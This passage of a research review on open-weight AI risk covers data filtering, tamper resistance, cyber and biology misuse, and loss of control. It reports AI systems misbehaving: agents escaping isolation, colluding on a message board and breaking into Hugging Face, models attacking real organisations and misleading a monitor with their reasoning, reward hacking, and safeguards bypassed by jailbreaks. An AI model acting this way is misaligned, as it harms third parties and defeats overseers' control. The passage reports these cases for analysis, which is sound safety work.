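Some researchers have tried to erase the knowledge itself after training, an approach called unlearning. The inventors of these methods often report that they survive hostile retraining on thousands of examples. Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers tested them, the best withstood only several hundred steps (updates to the weights). The longer-lasting methods tended to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes an ability as extremely hard to remove once a pre-trained model has it, and notes that recent research has therefore moved to pre-training.

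Data filtering removes dangerous material before the model is trained on it. Someone who wants the missing ability then has to teach it to the model, which should take more data and effort than uncovering an ability already in the weights.

### How long ignorance lasts

In the most detailed public test of this idea, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, varying only the data. They wanted the models to lack biology knowledge that is fairly harmless in itself but related to biological weapons.

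The filter began with a keyword search, which cleared about 92% of the pre-training documents. The strictest version discarded the rest. In the last stage of training, a milder version sent the flagged documents to a small language model, which cleared nearly half of them. This two-step filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

The standard multiple-choice test of this knowledge was easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scored 46%. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder version, and their general abilities showed no apparent loss.

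The team then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the missing subject. The filtered models still substantially resisted after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what the best post-training safeguards withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid the post-training safeguards. A small team could therefore retrain a filtered model for harmless work without accidentally restoring the knowledge.

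The 300 million tokens are only about 0.05% of the amount used in the original training. The run took 17 hours on two H200 chips, which would cost about $70 at $2 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run a hundred steps could probably run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be the main obstacle. The research datasets and tests they relied on had cost over $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material would be harder to collect, and nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

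### When the information comes from outside

A filtered model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and, with each one, gave the models a summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer. Both the filtered and unfiltered models did well. An agent with a web browser could look up some of the missing facts, so filtering protects less against agents than against chatbots that work from memory.

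Another safeguard, circuit breaking, trains a model to disrupt its own processing of a harmful topic. It made models much worse at using the supplied passages and worked well alongside filtering. But all of the safeguards failed when the team combined further training with outside information.

How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the search. If a search engine can find the answer, a person can find it without the model. But Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own field better than novices do. A model trained on a subject may likewise make better use of the web than one that wasn't, in which case filtering would still help. Casper and colleagues know of no one who has tested this in large models.

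Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. When other researchers removed toxic text from training data, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge because only a small share of documents contain it. A general tendency such as rudeness, they think, can develop without any particular fact. Bengio and colleagues also conclude that filtering works better for broad fields of knowledge than for narrower behaviours.

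The models in this experiment were small and could only answer test questions. OpenAI had less success with its larger open-weight model, gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company roughly halved the data from several biology-related sources. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so the two results are compatible, but a partial filter may achieve very little.

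### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 Moonshot AI announced that it had left cyberattack material out of the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro to limit misuse. It also published a comparison with a version trained without the cuts. Constantin (2026) gives the results in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. They come from Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws:

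| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |

The full version would have gained 57.2 points over Kimi K3, and the released version gained 47.7. The cuts therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement. Maier notes that a task counted as solved if the model succeeded within three attempts, which makes strong models look more alike. If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, then

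1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.905 gives p ≈ 54%, and 1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.81 gives p ≈ 43%.

Even on that measure, the released model is far more capable than Kimi K3, at about 13%.

The effect was probably small partly because the filtering came late. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a post-trained version of Kimi K3, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pre-training. According to Maier, Moonshot noticed that hacking ability rose steadily with more post-training. The company traced the rise to security content in its mid-training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept the general coding tasks.

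### Why coding skill limits filtering

Those coding tasks probably account for much of the remaining ability. To exploit or repair a flaw, an agent has to read unfamiliar code, predict how it will behave, run experiments and learn from the results. A filter strict enough to remove those skills would also remove most of what makes a coding agent useful. Casper and colleagues list this overlap between attack and defence as an unsolved problem for data filtering.

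OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss support this explanation. When Wallace and colleagues gave the model hacking exercises, it failed mostly because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up on promising ideas, problems that have little to do with security. Specialised training barely raised its scores. A later model that is better at long tasks in general should therefore be better at hacking too, even if its developer removes every document about cyberattacks from the training data.

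A later team can also train the ability back in, much as Cognition tripled SWE-2 Flash's score on ExploitBench.

Maier reports that Moonshot's stated aim was to keep open weights from pushing the limits of cyber capability, which is more modest than making the model safe, and that the company considered K3.1 Pro weaker than closed models that had been public for at least three months. Moonshot also argued that defenders benefit from open access, for instance when they check old code that rarely gets a security review. On Moonshot's own test, the cuts put K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, which it would otherwise have beaten. But the filtered model extended what open-weight models could do. AISI calls it the first open-weight model to match Claude Mythos 5 on the simulated networks mentioned earlier, although neither model completed the hardest one.

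### Testing what an adversary could build

Because others can retrain an open-weight model, testing only whether the released version refuses harmful requests reveals little about its risks. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, it tried to estimate how dangerous a capable adversary could make the larger version, gpt-oss-120b. Wallace and colleagues assumed an adversary with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then trained copies of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and did not release them.

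They compared these copies with OpenAI's closed model o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

- In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's four tests and scored lower on the other three. Across four outside tests, the two were about level.
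- In cybersecurity, no version of gpt-oss clearly beat o3. None of the models could complete a simulated network attack without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" in either field.

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. In biology, the modified version generally scored higher than DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, but mostly by small margins. On most of the tests, at least one of those models already scored about as well as the unmodified gpt-oss. The researchers did not retrain the competing models, so they probably overestimated gpt-oss's lead, which strengthens their conclusion that the release added only a little risk.

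### Why such a test goes out of date

A worst-case test shows only what one team achieved with the methods it had. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small and their scaffolds simple, and that additional pre-training might have produced a stronger result. Anyone with the weights can later try more data, better scaffolds or further pre-training, and new methods can make old models more capable.

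Falling prices also weaken the result. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need about 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of their professional-level hacking exercises. They thought that many attempts would be practical for a well-funded group working in private but would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. As running a model gets cheaper, more people can afford to make that many attempts in private.

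Comparing each release only with existing models also lets capability build up in small steps. If ten developers in turn release a model three points more capable than the last, each can truthfully say that it added little, but together they have added 30 points. Wallace and colleagues therefore recommend that developers consider a model's absolute danger as well as how much it adds. The same objection applies to Moonshot's policy of staying behind the closed frontier, because that frontier keeps moving.

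### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems in five areas. These are some of the main ones:

| Area | What researchers still need to work out |
|---|---|
| Training data | How to filter abilities that have both harmful and useful applications, and whether models can learn dangerous skills from innocent data |
| Resistance to tampering | How to remove knowledge deeply without damaging the rest of the model, and how to stop a model from using harmful information it finds |
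| Tests of modified models | Which modifications to test, and how to check thousands of models at a reasonable cost |
| Staged release | How to keep part of a model on the developer's servers without making it too slow or letting users reconstruct the hidden part |
| Tracing models | How to mark a model so that the mark survives compression and retraining, and how to work out which models it came from |

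Staged release would delay the loss of control over a model, and tracing would help people study its spread afterwards. Neither would make the weights themselves harder to misuse.

Developers rarely report work on these problems, though some may have done it without publishing it. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families from 2025. Six mentioned choosing training data for safety, but only gpt-oss reported tests of a modified model, and none mentioned training to resist tampering. Moonshot's with-and-without comparison is a step forward, but it measured the effect of the cuts, not how easily someone could reverse them.

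In 2026, researchers have made clearer progress in measuring resistance to tampering than in achieving it. *TamperBench* (2026) provides a common set of tests covering several kinds of modification, including harmless fine-tuning. Researchers had often tested each defence in their own way, or tested only the original model. A shared benchmark makes inflated claims easier to spot, because a safeguard that withstands one kind of modification can fail against another.

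Researchers are also trying to make filters more precise. O'Brien and colleagues discarded whole documents, including many harmless ones, while *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* targets individual tokens. Greater precision could preserve more useful knowledge, but developers would still have to apply the filter before pre-training. If they later find that it missed something important, they may have to retrain the model from scratch.

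## How much does this add to the danger of deliberate misuse?

Open-weight agents have made some cyberattacks cheaper and easier, and the clearest evidence comes from the second half of 2026. In biology, the added danger looks small for now, though the tests are fewer and weaker. A release's marginal risk is the danger it creates beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. It depends on what the models can do, how many people want to cause serious harm, and what is stopping them.

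### The argument from many users

As prices fall and methods spread, more people have a capable agent. An agent built on downloaded weights refuses fewer requests, and none once someone has trained the refusals away. If it runs on the user's own machine, no company can notice the user planning harm. More people are therefore likely to make serious attempts to cause harm, and more of those attempts are likely to succeed.

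Even a tiny risk per person adds up over a large group, just as an agent's chance of success adds up over repeated attempts. If each of n users independently has probability p of carrying out a serious attack, the chance of at least one attack is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each of 100,000 users has a one-in-100,000 chance of carrying out an attack, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%. With 500,000 users, it is over 99%. An attack could therefore be likely even if almost everyone who downloads the model uses it harmlessly.

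But p is a guess, and the answer is very sensitive to it. Suppose one user in 1,000 wants to cause serious harm, one in ten of those tries, and one in ten attempts succeeds. Then p is one in 100,000. If each of the three guesses is three times too high, p is 27 times too high and the 63% falls to about 4%. If each is three times too low, an attack is practically certain.

Users of the same model are also not independent, since they share its weaknesses. Suppose there is an even chance that a model is useless for a certain attack, and that otherwise each user's probability is two in 100,000. The average probability is still one in 100,000, but the chance of at least one attack falls to

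0.5 × (1 − 0.99998¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰) ≈ 43%.

The expected number of attacks is one in both cases, but a shared weakness makes it less likely that any attack happens and more likely that several happen together.

### Is capability what holds attackers back?

A better agent raises p only if lack of ability is stopping people, which is doubtful for terrorism. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, argues that terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and adaptable tools to sophisticated ones, and that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, expects the effect to be "cumulative rather than revolutionary", with propaganda and recruitment among the main uses.

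If terrorists do prefer simple methods, developers may be considering too few kinds of attack. An opinion article in Breaking Defense (2026) urges AI companies to treat conventional attacks as seriously as chemical, biological and nuclear ones. A preference for cheap, reliable tools is also only partly reassuring, because agents are getting cheaper and better training is making them more reliable.

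Skill has mattered more in cybercrime. Most attacks use known flaws that companies have not yet patched, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026), so criminals rarely need to find new ones. But turning a published fix into a working attack used to take expertise that few people had. Anthropic reported in June that frontier models had largely removed this obstacle. Its restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, built working exploits from 8 of 18 recent Firefox fixes.

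### What Kimi K3 could do in simulated attacks

UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government testers, evaluated Kimi K3 together in July 2026, days before Moonshot published the model's weights. The table combines results from their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with an exact score that The Decoder reported for the American models.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
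|---|---|---|---|
| Score on ExploitBench (41 tasks) | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Tasks in which the model gained full control of the target | – | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | – | 1 | 6 and 7 for the two best |

The network attack is set in a simulated company with about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that reaching step 17 of 32 is less than half the work, because the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge.

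One success in ten attempts is also an imprecise result, since the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. At a rate of 10%, an attacker would need 22 attempts for a 90% chance of at least one success. Repeated failures have no consequences in a simulation with no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, but on a real network one failure could alert the owner. The two institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directs it and gives it initial access.

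The comparison understates K3's value to an attacker in one respect. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but the public versions have those safeguards on. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. An attacker may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger public model that refuses.

K3 soon lost its place as the open-weight model most capable of hacking. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on ExploitBench in August. According to Pogorelec's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026), the security company Irregular then ran GLM-5.3 through 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded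 for an open-weight model.

Tests on public code can overstate a model's ability, though. In a separate exercise, Irregular planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had drawn on its memory of the original code, which it could not do with a company's private software.

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor, bypassed those safeguards with simple methods in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same methods did not work on Claude models with their safeguards on.

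### From published fixes to working attacks

When programmers repair a flaw in open-source software, the repair is often public before users receive the update. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. The model produced a working attack on each of the six versions of Firefox released between September 17 and October 26. Each attack could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious web page.

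Each success cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome browser failed, although the researchers spent around $100,000 on them.

The $1,000 figure leaves out the preparation. The Firefox work cost more than $100,000 in total, or at least $17,000 for each version attacked. The researchers wanted to imitate an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, but such a person could not have paid for the preparation and probably could not have designed it. A criminal group could do both, and if it shared its set-up, later users would need only the $1,000. One skilled team can therefore lower the cost for many less skilled people, much as a published training recipe does.

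The experiment also weakens the claim that danger comes mainly from people running models in private. The researchers used commercial services, which can monitor their customers, but no provider, including Z.ai itself, refused the work, and no safeguards were triggered. The researchers had presented the task as a security exercise, but their activity otherwise looked like a real attacker's.

Mozilla has since fixed another flaw that the attacks on the latest versions relied on, so future attempts should be harder. Ament and colleagues also recommend that software makers keep fixes private until they can release them, and release them faster. Firefox and Chrome already update every week, but GLM-5.3 needed less than two days to develop an attack.

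### Biology

Biologists use specialised AI models trained on biological data. Some developers publish the weights of these models but filter sensitive data out of the training set. Restoring the missing ability used to require experience in computational biology. In *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an April 2026 analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Righetti, Lukosiute and Black argue that coding agents are removing that obstacle.

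Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, asked Claude Code to retrain one such model on the kind of data the model's developers had excluded. The work took a weekend and cost about $760. Claude Code did most of the difficult parts itself and neither refused nor asked about the purpose. After retraining, the model was clearly better at predicting the data it had trained on. On data it had not seen, the improvement was smaller and could have been due to chance.

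The case is suggestive, but it included no comparison with someone working without an agent. Lukosiute already knew how to train AI models, and the agent could use training code that another group had since published. Righetti and colleagues judge that the retrained model adds little danger, because other public models already do better at the same predictions.

The agent in this experiment was closed, and its developer's control over the service did not prevent the retraining. Anthropic could still add a filter for such requests, but nobody could add one to an open-weight agent on a private machine. The best open-weight models have since overtaken the closed models of March 2026, when Lukosiute ran the experiment. Open-weight models can also be more permissive about biology. CAISI (2026) found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models in the comparison.

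Software skill may not be the main obstacle to misuse. Righetti and colleagues estimate that AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures, cost about $1 million to train, while the scientific data behind it cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. If harmful uses also depend on data that does not exist or is hard to get, better coding agents will add little to the danger. The GovAI analysis calls this uncertain and notes that some narrow but harmful tasks may need much less data.

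Laboratory work is also a barrier. *AI Scientist Agents and Biosecurity* argues that agents still struggle with hands-on work and unclear physical results, so they help well-funded groups with automated equipment more than lone amateurs. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks*, which tested closed models, reaches the compatible conclusion that AI widens access to some technical steps but does not yet automate the whole process. Righetti and colleagues therefore want governments to require companies that make DNA to screen orders, and to restrict access to the most sensitive new data. Both measures would work whichever model an attacker used.

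### Would small attacks come first?

In the Astral Codex Ten essay, Alexander doubts that such attacks would become common before governments acted. The median non-state attack in Wikipedia's list of bioterrorism incidents killed no one, and many plotters are caught before they release anything. Alexander also expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them 1,000 times as effective, so a small AI-assisted attack would alarm governments into banning open weights before a catastrophic one became possible.

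The median death toll is a poor guide to this kind of risk. If 99 attacks kill nobody and the hundredth kills 100,000 people, the median is zero but the average is 1,000. Most past attackers have failed, which is good evidence that the task was hard for them, but weaker evidence that it would be hard for people with much better help.

Alexander raises another objection: bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the warning period. If attempts occur at random at an average rate of λ a year and the period lasts T years, the chance of no attempt is

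e^(−λT).

Over a one-year period, that is 37% with one attempt a year and 5% with three. Alexander thinks that AI would make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get governments' attention.

This argument is more persuasive for hacking, where attacks are frequent and most damage is recoverable. Even there, a ban after the first serious incident would stop new releases but leave existing copies in use.

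### Defenders use the same models

Defenders can use open-weight models to search software for flaws before attackers do. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) reports that Z.ai and its partners used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including 1,097 of medium or high severity. Some of the flaws were about 40 years old. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview had already helped selected defenders find more than 10,000 flaws.

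When defenders find and fix flaws first, attackers have fewer to exploit. These efforts seem to be showing up in public records. Epoch AI (2026) counted around 1,550 serious flaws published by notable organisations in June, more than three times the monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April.

However, a fix protects users only once they install it. Companies often have to test an update first and may need to take systems offline to apply it. In the meantime, the published fix can help an attacker, as the Firefox experiment showed. Defenders with good software teams and fast updates may come out ahead, while a small company with old equipment could be worse off. Ament and colleagues make no claim about whether attackers or defenders will gain more overall.

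### How much of the risk is new?

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out a method for estimating marginal risk. An analyst specifies the threat, then assesses how much of the risk already exists without open models and how well current defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence of what the open model adds, assesses how hard that addition would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. When Kapoor and colleagues applied this method to earlier research on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, they found too little evidence to measure the marginal risk.

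How much open-weight agents raise the chance of an attack depends on the existing danger, which isn't zero because closed models can be misused too. Suppose existing tools lead to an average of one serious attack a year, and open-weight agents add 0.5. Under the formula for independent users, the chance of at least one attack in a year rises from 63% to 78%. If there had been no danger before, the same addition would raise the chance from zero to 39%. Open-weight agents add the same expected harm in both cases, so the expected number of attacks is a better measure of their effect than the chance of at least one.

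There is now reasonable evidence of some added risk in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3 gave anyone much of an ability that developers of closed models had kept behind safeguards or limited to selected defenders. Fasano and colleagues conclude that it "significantly" increases what malicious actors can do. A firmer estimate would require comparing attackers using GLM-5.3 with equally skilled attackers using a public closed model with its safeguards on, and counting real attacks as well as simulated ones.

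In biology, both direct comparisons found little added risk at the time. OpenAI's deliberately retrained gpt-oss scored only slightly higher than existing open-weight models, and the specialised model in the GovAI experiment was weaker than public alternatives. These results are weak evidence about more capable models.

Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still do not systematically compare a model with what is already available. They propose fixed triggers for repeating this comparison after release, because a comparison on release day cannot establish how much harm a model will do later. A developer that finds a higher risk the second time can still warn defenders and hold back its next model.

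## Could such an agent escape its operator's control?

In 2026, models under test at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into real organisations' systems. The developers had not intended this and often took weeks or months to find out. In the cases with detailed accounts, the developers could still stop the models, so none was a complete loss of control. An agent built on downloaded weights may have nobody watching it, but it is also weaker than the best closed models. Researchers disagree about whether the weaker oversight or the lower capability matters more.

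### Where would loss of control begin?

In a series of essays that began in 2025, Dickson argues that most research on controlling AI asks which precautions a developer should take, and so wrongly assumes that the developer wants to take any. Dickson expects large laboratories and governments to take basic precautions even in a race, because they have the money and motive to do so, but someone who builds an agent on an open-weight model may take none.

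Dickson's example of such an operator is the anonymous developer of ChaosGPT, who in April 2023 used AutoGPT, an early scaffold, to run an agent told to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. The agent did no serious damage. AutoGPT relied on OpenAI's closed models at the time, so running through a company's service did not prevent the experiment. Dickson's essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* (2025) predicts more such experiments, as well as agents that people run without safeguards to make money.

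Dickson disputes the view that loss of control is mainly a problem for large laboratories. That view assumes that the most capable models will stay well ahead of the open-weight ones, so the laboratories will see dangerous behaviour first and report it, and the world can then stop the release of similar models. Dickson doubts each step. A laboratory might keep quiet, researchers have not agreed on what would count as a serious warning sign, and one developer that keeps releasing its weights can undo everyone else's restraint. Governments would also find a worldwide ban hard to enforce.

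Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI control, replied that Dickson was confusing two questions. Safety techniques are useful only to developers who are willing to use them, so research on those techniques has to assume a willing developer. That assumption doesn't mean the researchers expect every developer to be careful. The reply is fair, but it doesn't address what to do about careless developers.

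### How careless training could cause harm

A builder can make an agent misbehave without intending to. The clearest laboratory evidence is emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 when they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and it began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions that had nothing to do with programming.

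*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the model gave misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance. When the researchers presented the same flawed code as material for a security course, most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared, so the apparent intention behind the examples seems to matter more than the code.

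In the 2026 paper's experiment, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 27.7% of the time. Blocking one pattern of internal activity throughout fine-tuning reduced this to zero. Adding the same pattern to a model that had never been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time. The model must therefore have had the tendency already, and fine-tuning brought it out.

Later work has confirmed the effect and shown its limits. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and found that the rate of misalignment varied with the model, the data and the training set-up. Two models with the same rate could also be misaligned in quite different ways. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) found in all 12 settings it tested that the misbehaviour spread less to prompts that the original model represented as further from the training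 data, so a team could estimate the spread before training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes the effect as broad but uneven across questions.

A small team could easily miss a problem like this. If 6% of answers are misaligned, the chance that ten independent test answers all look normal is

(1 − 0.06)¹⁰ ≈ 54%.

*Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common fixes can hide misaligned behaviour until something in the context triggers it, so retesting a model after a fix may not show whether the behaviour is gone.

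These rates do not measure how often ordinary agent training goes wrong, because researchers deliberately chose datasets that produce the effect. A disturbing answer in a chat is also very different from a harmful action by an agent.

### From cheating on tests to breaking into systems

Reinforcement learning can lead to misbehaviour more directly, because it can reward an agent for cheating. *Conditional misalignment* cites two studies that link such cheating to broader misbehaviour. In *School of Reward Hacks*, models that learned to cheat on harmless tasks became misaligned in other ways, and *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* found a similar effect in the kind of training a developer itself uses.

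OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a real case of this process. During one training run, an internal research model increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected system settings and tested the limits of its tools. Training then reinforced this behaviour. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep separate also found a way to leave each other messages, and some reached the internet.

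In July OpenAI gave the model a very hard hacking test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. The agents rarely gave up. They searched for answers on other companies' systems, and on July 11 they broke into Hugging Face. METR, an outside investigator, counted about 700 agents in the attack and 1,200 on the message board, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

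Much of this effort was unnecessary even for cheating, because most of the agents already had the answer they needed. They believed that the test would also check how they had found it, but OpenAI's version did not. One agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Other agents refused to take part.

A small team could recreate several of these conditions by accident. Weak checks are common in practice tasks, as the Tmax team found, and all-or-nothing rewards give an agent no credit for admitting that a task is impossible. The small team might then leave several agents running overnight with broad permissions. It would probably use a much weaker model than OpenAI's, but it might also have no security staff.

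When OpenAI later tested for the same behaviour, using ChatGPT's normal scaffold and instructions reduced a model's tendency to break into infrastructure by more than 100-fold in some cases. Someone who downloads an open-weight model has to supply these protections themselves. A careful team can do this and also specify which systems the agent may touch.

### The other incidents of 2026

OpenAI's agents found their own way to escape. But at Anthropic and Meta, configuration errors had left an internet connection open, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). Meta told Fortune (2026) that its model had behaved much like the models in the earlier cases and promised a full account.

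Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three Claude models that broke into real organisations while trying to complete hacking exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 real systems ran it during the hour or so it was available.

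Anthropic at first considered these incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. It changed its assessment in September and now thinks the models interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing, and were reckless about possible harm. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model mostly continued, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

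Mythos 5's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's monitoring systems, which accepted that the environment was simulated and would have missed the incident. A small team that checks its agent by reading the agent's own explanations could make the same mistake.

Google's case involved Irregular, the testing company that had also run the Anthropic exercises. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Gemini entered three companies' systems in May and stopped once it identified them as real. Google did not regard the model's behaviour as misalignment and said it had caused no damage, according to *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (Xinhua, 2026).

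Kimi K3, the only open-weight model in this group, did less harm. In August the security firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had found an open internet connection during a test of defensive skills. It downloaded the answers instead of solving the tasks but attacked nobody, according to The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). Frontier's researchers call this specification gaming, which means pursuing the score instead of the task, according to eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap*. They consider the case worrying because anyone can run K3, whereas the American models were unreleased or had reduced safeguards. But K3 had an easy way to cheat, so the test doesn't show what it would have done without one.

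All of these cases arose in cybersecurity tests, and in most of them the testers had told the model to attack something. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. However, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online in a separate British government test. The testers had deliberately given it internet access, so closing an accidental connection would not have prevented the incident.

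### How long detection took

Large developers keep detailed records, but having them did not mean that anyone read them in time.

| Developer | First known event | When the developer recognised the incident | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | First unauthorised message on May 12; Hugging Face breach on July 11 | July 19 to 20 | July 21 |
| Anthropic | January | July 24 for three incidents; August for the one from January | July 30 and September |
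| Google | May | Late July, when Irregular told it | September 18 |

OpenAI had an earlier chance to catch this. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related outage in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring agents' written reasoning but did not use it in these tests. It estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach.

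Anthropic looked for incidents only after OpenAI's disclosure. Its first search covered about 141,000 test runs and missed the January case. A later search of 481 million records found no further incidents as serious as the first four. The two victims Anthropic could reach in July had noticed nothing. Google had judged it did not need to disclose its incidents publicly, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

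This record supports both sides of the dispute. The most serious known incidents began with large companies' models, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions dozens more that METR had documented across the major developers. But large companies are also where people look for incidents. An agent running on someone's own machine could do similar things without leaving any record that an outsider would search. Dickson's doubt that laboratories can be relied on to report problems also looks reasonable, although several eventually published unusually detailed accounts.

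### Would a lead over open-weight models be enough?

Shlegeris thinks the world is better off if some developers, preferably the most powerful, keep their models under control, even if others run misaligned models without safeguards. People could use the controlled models to defend against the others and to compete with them for resources and in research. Alexander similarly argues in the Astral Codex Ten essay that if closed models are aligned and open-weight ones are dangerous, a lead of about six months gives people warning and time to prepare. He expects defenders to keep the advantage afterwards.

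Both arguments depend on the leading models being trustworthy. Alexander acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to align AI. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The newer models would probably behave better with full safeguards than they did in those tests, but a defender would still need to supervise them closely.

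The warning time is also shorter than the lead:

useful warning = lead − time to notice and disclose the problem.

OpenAI took 70 days from the first unauthorised message to public disclosure, which would leave less than four months of a six-month lead. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, so a six-month lead would have given no warning. Laboratories often finish models months before releasing them, which lengthens the lead, but only if they notice problems during that time and tell others.

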